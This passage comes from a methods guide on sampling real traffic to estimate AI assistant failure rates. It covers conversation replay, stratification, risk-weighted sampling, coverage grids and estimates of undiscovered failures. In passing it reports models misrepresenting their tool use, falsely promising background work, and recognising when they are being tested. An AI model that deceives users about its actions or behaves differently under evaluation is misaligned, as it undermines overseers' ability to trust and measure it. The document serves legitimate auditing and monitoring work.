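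Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate in 8. Replay is therefore most useful for spotting changes. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that gap came from differences between the replay software and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

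Replays also look much more like real use than conventional tests do. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked to tell tests from real use, labeled 5.12% of replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real traffic and 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations. (A later section covers how models behave when they recognize a test.)

A replay keeps the earlier turns, so it can reveal failures that a single-turn query can't. If the shop replays 300 conversations that have already passed turn 14, it has a 95% chance of seeing Fault C. But each replay adds only one answer, so it can miss a failure that builds up over several of the new model's own answers. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that replaying more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

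Replay is harder when the model works with files, websites or other tools. The files may have changed since the original session, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the auditor wants to predict. For about 120,000 of OpenAI's own coding sessions, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past tool responses, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

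### Privacy and auditors without logs

Sampling real use means that a person or a model reads what users typed. OpenAI has outside contractors review anonymized ChatGPT conversations to evaluate its models, and it acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Someone who describes an unusual illness in a small town can still be identifiable after names and account numbers are deleted. Sampling only users who consent protects the others but leaves out their conversations, and the auditor can't tell from the remaining conversations how the missing ones differ.

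The shop owns its assistant's logs, but outside auditors of a developer's model generally can't see the equivalent, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to two older OpenAI models in return for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer models and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

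The public data predicted real rates to within a factor of about three on average. Individual predictions were less reliable, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11. For six kinds of failure involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool use, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, so they offer few chances for such failures to occur. All of these checks used OpenAI's models, as did the WildChat users, so the errors could be larger for other companies' models.

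OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the first participants in OpenAI's pilot program for outside researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reviewing a company's evaluations is different from sampling its traffic. An auditor without access to the traffic logs can still write the sampling plan and the scoring rule, have the developer run them, and ask for the counts. The auditor then relies on the developer to follow the plan, unless someone can check part of the sample on site.

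### Dividing the traffic into strata

An auditor who knows something about the traffic can do better than a plain random sample. The auditor divides the frame into strata, samples each one at random, and weights each result by the stratum's share of the traffic:

estimated failure rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (s_h / n_h)

The whole frame has N queries, N_h of them in stratum h. The auditor samples n_h queries from each stratum and finds s_h failures. The standard estimate of the overall failure rate multiplies each stratum's sample failure rate, s_h/n_h, by its share of the frame, N_h/N, and adds the results. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares ways of choosing tests for models that work on program code, uses this estimate. It also treats finding as many failures as possible and estimating the failure rate as separate goals.

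Suppose that 80% of the shop's queries concern orders and returns, and the assistant gets 0.25% of them wrong. The other 20% concern delivery charges, and it gets 4% of those wrong. Together these errors give Fault A its overall rate of 1%. The auditor samples 500 queries from each stratum and finds 1 failure in the first and 20 in the second. The estimated overall rate is 0.8 × 1/500 + 0.2 × 20/500, or 0.96%. Dividing all 21 failures by all 1,000 queries would give 2.1%, which is wrong because the auditor deliberately made delivery queries half of the sample, when they are only 20% of the shop's queries.

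For the most precise overall rate from n queries, the best split is the one named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k, where S_h = √(p_h (1 − p_h))

A stratum gets more queries if it is larger or if its answers vary more between right and wrong. In the example, 1,000 queries divide into about 505 on orders and returns and 495 on delivery charges. This reduces the standard error to 0.25 percentage points, from 0.31 with a plain random sample of the same size. A plain random sample would need about 1,580 queries to be as precise. Splitting the queries 800 to 200, in proportion to traffic, would be only about 2% more efficient than not stratifying.

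The formula depends on the failure rates p_h, which the auditor doesn't know yet. A small pilot sample or last year's audit can supply rough values. If these values are wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, because its weights come from the traffic counts.

### Finding Fault B

Neyman allocation is a poor way to look for Fault B. The formula treats all failures alike, and questions about combining cleaning products make up only 0.05% of traffic, so they would get less than one query in 1,000. The auditor should set a minimum for this stratum before dividing the rest of the budget.

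Within the stratum, the assistant recommends a poisonous combination in 1 of 50 queries, so a test of 150 queries has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one failure. Random sampling from all traffic would need about 300,000 queries to reach the same probability. That is 2,000 times as many, because the stratum contains all the failures but is only one two-thousandth of the traffic. The shop receives only about 500 queries in the stratum each year, so it could also read every recorded answer, and it should expect to find about ten dangerous ones.

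The saving depends on where the auditor draws the boundary:

| Queries the auditor samples | Number per year | Chance of Fault B per query | Queries for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| Any mention of a cleaning product | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Questions about combining two products | 500 | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Questions about garden chemicals | 2,000 | 0 | No number is enough |

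An auditor who wrongly suspects garden chemicals can send thousands of queries without seeing the fault. A less obvious mistake is to pick the right topic but find its queries by searching for product names. That search misses customers who write "the blue stuff under the sink", and the fault may be most common in their conversations. A somewhat too wide stratum is the safer error because it only requires more queries, whereas a sample from a stratum that excludes the failures can't find them. Reserving part of the budget for random queries from the remaining traffic gives some protection, but not much if the fault occurs in only 1 in 100,000 queries.

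### Setting aside what cannot fail

Auditors can also use strata to exclude queries on which the system cannot fail. If these make up a share s of the frame, the auditor samples only the rest and multiplies the failure rate found there by 1 − s. For rare failures, this reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 1/(1 − s).

In September 2026, Eamaz and Soltanalian measured the gain from leaving out queries that cannot fail in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*. They tested versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that is far simpler than a chat assistant. Each query combined a text with a change to one weight in the model's final layer. A failure was a changed prediction in half of the tests and a new error in the other half. They had proved that 82% to 96.5% of the combinations, depending on the test, could not fail. With 4,096 queries,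 leaving these out made the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate) 5.36 to 28.69 times smaller. This agrees with the factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of combinations left out, which runs from 5.6 to 28.6.

The 95% upper limits improved much less, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.61. At that sample size, much of the upper limit consists of the failure rate itself, which no sampling method can reduce. With 256 queries, the improvement was a factor of 2.2 to 4.6.

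Nobody can prove that a category of conversations with a large assistant contains no failures, but some traffic may bypass the model. If a fixed script answers 60% of a shop's messages, excluding them from the sample makes the variance of the estimated failure rate 2.5 times smaller. A topic that merely seems harmless doesn't qualify for exclusion, because the calculation assumes that the excluded messages contain no failures, and any that they do contain make the reported rate too low.

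### Sampling risky queries more often

Instead of drawing firm boundaries, the auditor can give each query its own chance of selection, higher where failure seems likelier. The estimate then corrects for this by dividing each observation by that chance:

estimated failure rate = Σ (y_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i)

Here y_i is 1 if query i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and π_i is the probability of selecting that query on any one draw. The auditor has to record π_i when sampling, because it is usually impossible to reconstruct later.

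*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses this method daily to measure how much of what people view breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking item some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. The score affects only which items the system examines, and a language model given Pinterest's written policy decides whether they are violations. A worse risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation of severe deterioration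 in the score, the confidence interval widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Too much emphasis on risk makes the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. Suppose that a word filter flags 10,000 of the shop's million queries, and the auditor samples 500 flagged queries and 500 others. Each flagged query then represents 20 in the year's traffic, and each of the others represents 1,980. One failure that the filter missed changes the estimate as much as 99 that it caught. For estimating the overall rate, these 1,000 queries are only about as informative as 510 random ones, by a standard measure called the effective sample size. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the risk score unchanged narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than that, because a few heavily weighted items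 dominated the result. They advise using the mildest emphasis on risk that still finds enough violations.

When an audit finds no failures, the formula gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero, whatever the sample size. That standard error is misleading, so the auditor can instead apply the rule of three separately to the flagged and unflagged queries.

If the selection probabilities are unknown, auditors have to keep the enriched part of the sample separate from the rest. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test built from long-running real conversations, includes a sample drawn in proportion to traffic, in which only 40 messages have answers that depend on memory. Theiteration of the test deliberately adds 364 more such messages. It calculates rates that describe the traffic only from the proportional sample and uses the added messages for comparisons that would be too uncertain with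 40 cases.

### Sampling in proportion to possible harm

Financial auditors use a version of this method called monetary-unit sampling, which selects individual pounds or dollars instead of invoices. Suppose a company has invoices worth £1 million and the auditor wants 100 selections. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total, starts at a random point and selects the invoice containing every 10,000th pound. An invoice for £500 has a 5% chance of selection, while one for £25,000 is certain to be selected. If the auditor finds no errors, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the invoices are overstated by no more than 3% of their total value, or £30,000.

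An AI auditor can weight queries by possible harm instead of money. The shop might give 1 point to an ordinary query and 2,000 points to a question about combining cleaning products. The 500 dangerous questions a year then have about as many points in total as all the other traffic, so they receive about half of the draws. With 300 draws, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding Fault B and a 78% chance of finding Fault A. The share of failures in this sample estimates the failure rate weighted by these points. To estimate the ordinary failure rate from the same answers, the auditor divides each result by its query's selection probability.

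The points are a value judgment. People who would choose a number other than 2,000 will get different harm-weighted rates, so the audit report should publish the point scale. They can still agree on the ordinary failure rate, because its formula corrects for the points the auditor used.

Monetary-unit sampling is bad at finding understated items. An invoice recorded at £10 that should read £10,000 has a 0.1% chance of selection. Harm-based sampling has a similar weakness, because it concentrates on harms the auditor has already imagined. The shop's auditor might give 1 point to a question about removing limescale, although the assistant could answer it by recommending a dangerous mixture.

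### Searching for failures directly

In a purely targeted search, the auditor looks wherever failures seem most likely and keeps no record of selection probabilities. The auditor can then prove, for example, that the assistant sometimes promises forbidden refunds, but cannot estimate how often it does so, however many instances the search finds.

Auditors can search for problems by looking for unhappy users. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations and mark those in which the user's mood worsens. They then look for something the assistant did that might explain the change, and group similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior.

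A factor of two is modest compared with Pinterest's 6 to 11, but it would roughly halve the number of conversations an auditor must read to find a given number of violations. The main advantage is that nobody has to name the failure beforehand. In one case, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the assistant wrote one that removed entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

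This method depends on users reacting. At the shop, a customer may pay a misquoted delivery charge without noticing. Someone who receives a forbidden promise of a refund will probably be pleased, and a customer who follows a dangerous cleaning tip may never return to the chat. Sheahan's judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but the search still began with conversations where the user's mood had worsened.

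To learn how common a newly found failure is, the auditor writes a scoring rule for it and applies the rule to a random or stratified sample. The instances that led to the discovery don't count toward the rate, since the auditor found them by searching for failures.

### When use changes after the sample

A sample describes the period it came from. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Changes in how people used the models may explain only part of this variation, because OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those periods. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. At Pinterest, changes in topic and unclear labeling decisions cause more of the daily variation in many policy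 areas than sampling error does, so a larger sample would not steady those figures.

Stratified results are easier to update when traffic changes. Suppose questions about delivery charges rise from 20% to 40% of the shop's traffic in December. Without running new queries, the auditor can keep the measured failure rates of 0.25% and 4% and change only the weights. The overall rate rises from 1% to 1.75% (0.6 × 0.25% + 0.4 × 4%). This works only if the failure rate within each stratum has stayed the same. If the shop starts selling swimming-pool chemicals, no old stratum covers the new questions, and the auditor has to sample them.

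## Measuring what has been covered and deciding when to stop

An auditor can measure the failure rate in every stratum and still miss a kind of query that belongs to none of them, such as the shop's questions about swimming-pool chemicals. Software testers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, which is the share of lines of code, classes of input or combinations of settings that their tests have tried. They can also use a formula from wartime code-breaking to estimate the chance that one more test will reveal a new kind of failure.

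### What code coverage predicts

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Decision coverage is the share of the program's branches that the tests take. A branch is one of the routes the program can follow after a condition such as "if the order is over £50". A test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is harder to interpret, because a faulty line can run without doing anything visibly wrong.

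In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) assembled 31,000 random test suites for five large Java programs. They planted small errors in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more, but largely because they contained more tests. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation between coverage and errors caught was at least 0.80 across all suites and about zero among suites of the same size. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

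*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes later co-wrote, criticizes this design. In one of its examples, 23 of 6,068 tests expose a bug, so a random tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time. When nearly every suite catches the bug, there is little variation for a measure of suite quality to explain, and even a perfect measure could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. The paper's own experiment used 231 real bugs and built suites by adding only tests that increased coverage. On average, these suites were more likely to catch the bug than random suites of the same size.

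The two results are compatible. Coverage is useful for choosing which test to add next, but it is a poor measure of the quality of a finished suite. If an audit report states that the queries covered 95% of the planned categories, readers learn that 5% went untested, but very little about the other 95%.

### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

A language model runs nearly the same code for every message, so one question about delivery times would score close to 100% on statement coverage. Safe and dangerous answers differ in the numbers that pass through the code.

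Researchers have therefore tried counting neurons, the model's small computing units. In the simplest version, a neuron is covered when a test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. DeepCT, one of several extensions, counts combinations of neurons instead. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that this can take a lot of computing power for large models. All of these measures require white-box access, and they may also reward the wrong tests. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that higher neuron coverage doesn't reliably mean that a suite finds more defects. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes neuron coverage as largely unexplored for the type of model behind current chatbots, so auditors have no good reason yet to rely on it.

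### A grid of situations

Coverage of input classes carries over much better. The auditor lists the factors that might affect the model's behavior, gives each a few values, and records which combinations the audit has tried. For the shop, these might be 8 topics, 3 languages, 4 types of customer, 3 levels of tool access (none, order lookup, and order lookup with refunds) and 4 conversation lengths, the longest being 15 turns or more. This grid has 8 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 1,152 cells.

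An empty cell is a gap the auditor can name and fill. If every test in the longest category is in English, for example, nobody has checked for Fault C in the other languages. A filled cell is much weaker evidence that no gap exists. One question about whether bleach stains cotton would fill a cell under "cleaning products" without testing for Fault B, which occurs only when customers ask about combining two products. The grid also contains only the factors its author thought of.

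### Fitting every pair into a few dozen tests

Grids grow quickly. Ten factors with four values each have 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Combination testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. A test sets all the factors at once, so it covers many pairs. With three factors of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

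| Test | Language | Refund tool | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Off | Short |
| 2 | English | On | Long |
| 3 | Polish | Off | Long |
| 4 | Polish | On | Short |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. Testers call such a table a covering array. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, so the array must cover 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, real arrays may need two to three times this minimum, because tests inevitably repeat some pairs. The same estimate gives the cost of covering larger combinations:

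| Values that must appear together | Combinations to cover | Minimum tests | Realistic number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 32–48 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 128–192 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 512–768 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 8,192–12,288 |

Programs such as ACTS and PICT generate the arrays, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes. The tester can exclude impossible combinations, such as a one-turn conversation in which the customer changes their mind.

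*M³-Test* explains that what the array guarantees depends on how the factors are defined. If the shop combines four languages and four types of customer into one factor with 16 values, testing every pair means trying each of the 16 with every topic. If language and customer type are separate factors, a much smaller array is enough, but it no longer guarantees that a Polish-speaking tradesperson will ask about every topic.

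### The evidence for testing pairs

Pair testing works if most faults depend on only one or two settings. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 meters and its flow rate was below 2.2 liters per minute. Testing each setting alone could miss this fault, but testing all pairs would include the combination that triggers it.

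Kuhn and colleagues collected data on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had records detailed enough to analyze. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six. In a NASA spacecraft's planning software, pair testing detected over 80% of two classes of planning error but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface.

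These figures may not apply to language models. Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur, while a model may fail only occasionally. Suppose the shop's assistant misstates the returns policy in 1 of 50 conversations that combine Polish with the refund tool. An array of 48 tests includes that pair about three times, which gives a 6% chance of seeing the failure. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to run the whole array about 50 times, with new wording each time. That takes 2,400 conversations, which is far fewer than a million but many more than the original 48.

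The method also assumes that all inputs that share a value behave alike. This is reasonable for a switch with two positions but not for a topic, which customers can raise in countless ways. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to variables with few distinct values and to software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A long conversation is such a sequence. They also ask for studies of other kinds of software before anyone assumes the pattern holds there.

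*TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier work on deep learning used covering arrays to make test inputs more varied, without modeling how the factors interact to change a model's behavior. Variety is a good enough reason for an auditor to use a covering array, which prevents the auditor from testing difficult topics only in English and other languages only on easy topics.

### Dividing inputs into classes or testing at random

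Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated picking test inputs at random and dividing inputs into classes and testing each class. They concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, doubted this result, varied the simulation's assumptions and got similar results. In the original setup, 32 random tests were as effective as one test in each of 25 classes, so random testing is the better choice if devising the classes takes more work than running seven extra tests.

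Dividing the inputs into classes helped more when Hamlet and Taylor made the failure-prone classes rare in ordinary use. In one such simulation, testing by class had a 71% chance of finding a failure, compared with 48% for random testing. They concluded that the advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures can occur, and that making the classes more uniform matters little.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out when division helps. Random testing has the detection probability given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^n. If class i has failure rate p_i and receives n_i of the tests, the formula for testing by class is:

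detection probability = 1 − Π (1 − p_i)^(n_i)

This probability is high if some class has a high failure rate. If the failures are spread thinly through a large class that gets few tests, the probability can be far lower than with random testing.

Suppose one topic makes up 82% of the shop's traffic and nine others make up 2% each. The overall failure rate is 1%, and the auditor can send 300 queries.

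| Where all the failures occur | 30 queries per topic | Queries in proportion to traffic | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small topic, where half of the answers are wrong | Over 99.9% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| The large topic, where 1.2% of the answers are wrong | 31% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

An auditor who gives every topic equal attention does extremely well in the first case and badly in the second. Dividing the queries in proportion to traffic is never worse than random sampling. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report a proof that no other way of dividing the tests guarantees this regardless of where the failures are. Proportional division is not guaranteed to do better than random sampling, though in an experiment on programs with planted errors, an especially fine proportional division improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

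All of this assumes that the tester knows nothing about where the failures are. Gutjahr (1999) modeled the failure rates as uncertain instead of fixed and found that testing by class compares better with random testing than earlier analyses suggested. The shop knows even more, since it has good reason to worry about questions on combining cleaning products. Hamlet and Taylor criticize testing by class but consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare for random tests to reach. They object to treating success on a few clever tests as evidence of everyday reliability. The stratified samples in the previous section avoid this mistake.

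### The chance that the next test shows something new

An auditor who has filled the whole grid still needs a rule for when to stop. The most useful one comes from research on fuzzing, in which testers try to crash a program by sending it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to an ecologist's search for new species. The ecologist can estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to an unseen species without knowing how many unseen species there are.

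The formula, called the Good-Turing estimator, grew out of Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes:

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

The chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is about f₁/n, where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose an auditor samples 2,000 conversations at random and sorts the failures into kinds, 6 of which appear only once. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

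Removing one conversation from the sample shows why the formula works. Its failure would be new to someone who had read the other 1,999 only if no other conversation contained that kind of failure, which is true of exactly 6 conversations. A kind that appeared 50 times affects the overall failure rate but provides little information about what remains undiscovered.

The inverse, n/f₁, is the expected number of further conversations until the next discovery, here about 333. If running and reading a conversation costs £2, finding the next new kind of failure will cost about £670. The auditor can compare that price with the harm an unknown failure might cause. By the same estimate, about 300 of every 100,000 future conversations will contain a kind of failure that the audit did not find. Because f₁ is only six, the true number could be nearly twice as high.

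If the audit has found no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) avoids this by counting all kinds of program behavior, not just failures. A first failure would be a new kind of behavior, so it can't be more likely than new behavior as a whole. If 40 kinds of acceptable answer each appear once in 2,000 conversations, the estimated upper limit is 2%. The rule of three is a better choice when the conversations are a random sample, because it gives a much lower upper limit of 0.15%.

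The formula can also measure how well a sample covers the grid. If 120 of the 2,000 conversations are each the only one in their cell, about 6% of future conversations will fall into cells that the sample never reached. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applied a related measure to systems that recognize physical activity from wearable sensors, and found that the gap in coverage can grow sharply as situations are defined more realistically. A coarse grid can therefore make coverage look better than it is.

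### Discovery estimates for AI agents

In November 2026, Li, Hays and colleagues adapted the estimate to AI testing in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. An auditor who recalculates f₁/n after every conversation and stops when it looks low will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. The paper's method replaces the estimate with an upper limit that holds however often the auditor checks it (the section on audit designs covers tests of this type).

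They tested the method on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, in which a judge model had identified the failures. Automatic grouping produced 538 kinds of failure. The chance that the next session would show a new kind started at about 15% and was still close to 10% after 3,000 sessions. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that this chance was below 10%. Reaching the 0.3% in the example above would take a far longer test.

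Checking every session by hand takes a lot of work, so Li and colleagues also had an imperfect judge model label the failures and used accurate labels for a random part of the sample. This version needed only 896 accurate labels but ran 8,943 sessions before stopping.

Both the simple estimate and the new limit depend on what counts as a kind of failure. If every failure counts as unique, the chance of finding a new kind equals the failure rate and doesn't fall as the audit continues. Merging categories lowers the estimate. Suppose that four of the six kinds in the shop's sample are misquoted charges for different delivery zones. Treating them as one kind leaves only two that appeared once, so the estimate drops from 0.3% to 0.1% even though the assistant is no better. Li and colleagues suggest a practical definition in which a failure is new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented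 it. The auditor should write down the chosen definition before the count begins.

The estimate also ignores severity. Fault B occurs in 1 of 100,000 queries, so it contributes almost nothing to a 0.3% chance of discovery. An auditor could reach a target ten times stricter without seeing the fault. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if a vanishingly rare one can do unlimited damage.

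### Why adaptive search distorts the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate applies only to the sampling method that produced the data. After 2,000 single-turn queries, it gives the chance that another single-turn query will show something new, so a low estimate is no reason to stop looking for Fault C in long conversations.

Adaptive auditors change their method as they go, which makes the formula unreliable. An auditor who finds an odd refund promise will naturally try variations of the same query. That kind of promise soon appears ten times instead of once, so f₁ falls and the estimate of what remains to be found drops, even though the auditor has only searched one area. An auditor who keeps jumping to unfamiliar topics can make the estimate too high. Li and colleagues' method can correct for adaptive sampling, but only if the auditor knows how much more or less likely each query was in the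 audit than in real use, which an expert following a hunch does not know.

Adaptive search is still better at finding failures. *CART* (2026), an automated system that uses each result to choose the next test, found more failures than a fixed list of tests on every model for which the comparison was available.

The shop can use both methods if it keeps the counts separate. It first runs the adaptive search and lists every kind of failure it finds. It then draws 2,000 fresh conversations at random and counts the kinds of failure that appear exactly once in that sample and are not on the list. If six kinds appear exactly once and four of them are already on the list, two remain, so the chance that the next random conversation will show a kind of failure new to the whole audit is about 2/2,000, or 0.1%.

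## Repeated answers, similar prompts and scoring errors

The formulas for sample size and for new kinds of failure treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence that the judge has scored correctly. In practice, auditors often send one prompt several times or send ten rewordings of it, and judges make mistakes. (A prompt here is the wording of a query, so sending one prompt ten times makes ten queries.)

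### What 1,000 answers are worth

Suppose an auditor sends the shop's assistant 100 prompts, ten times each. The 900 repeats add no information if each prompt either always fails or never does, but they are as informative as 900 new prompts if every prompt is equally likely to fail. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between prompts. Here it ranges from 1 in the first case to 0 in the second.

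Survey statisticians use ρ to calculate the design effect, the factor by which repetition increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If an auditor collects m answers to each prompt, each answer shares its prompt with m − 1 others. Each of these adds ρ times one answer's variance, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers to each of 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 1,000 answers then estimate the failure rate only as precisely as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent answers. At this correlation, even unlimited repeats of the 100 prompts would give no more precision than 200 independent answers.

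If all 1,000 answers are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6% with 182 trials, instead of 0.3% with 1,000. The limit is approximate because the chance of a clean result also depends on how the failures are spread among the prompts. The auditor can't estimate ρ from a clean audit, since all the results are the same, and has to take it from a pilot or an earlier audit, or count each prompt once, which gives a limit of 3%.

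Rewordings and other close variants need the same correction, with m as the number of variants from one source. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the correction on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each of its school math problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, so those 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect raised its coverage to between 93% and 98% in the tests that reused templates.

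The correction worked less well when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as low as 76%. It will probably also work less well for auditors who count a prompt as a failure if any of several answers breaks the rule.

No single value of ρ suits every audit. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Results from ten earlier systems predicted this loss to within 3% for a typical new system, so last year's audit can help plan this year's. However, both tests measure skill, and rule violations may cluster differently.

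### New prompts or more repeats

With k prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is:

variance = p(1 − p) × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)]

Here p is the overall failure rate. More repeats reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more prompts reduce both. If the total number of answers is fixed, the estimate is therefore most precise when each prompt is different and sent only once.

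*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed number of queries on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Sending every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first and tried rewordings only after all 200 questions had been used.

Repeats can still be worthwhile if prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs C and each answer costs c, the best number of answers per prompt is:

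m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose that writing and checking a prompt costs £9, running and scoring an answer costs £1, and ρ is 0.5. The formula gives three answers per prompt. A budget of £1,200 then buys 100 prompts with three answers each, equivalent to 150 independent trials. With the same budget, one answer per prompt would give 120 trials, and ten answers per prompt would give the equivalent of about 115. Prompts from the shop's logs cost almost nothing, so the auditor should send each of them only once.

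Repeats are essential for measuring elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces a failure when the model answers it again. Imagine two assistants that both fail on 1% of queries. One always fails on 1% of the prompts, while the other has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. A single try at each of many prompts can't distinguish them, but the developer needs to know which it is, because only the first assistant has a short list of prompts to repair. (Elicitation probabilities also allow forecasts of failures too rare for the sample to show, which the next section covers.)

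If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 10%, a single try misses the failure nine times out of ten. The auditor needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An efficient plan is to send many prompts once, then repeat those whose answers failed or came close. The auditor estimates each repeated prompt's elicitation probability from the repeats alone, and the overall failure rate from the first answers alone.

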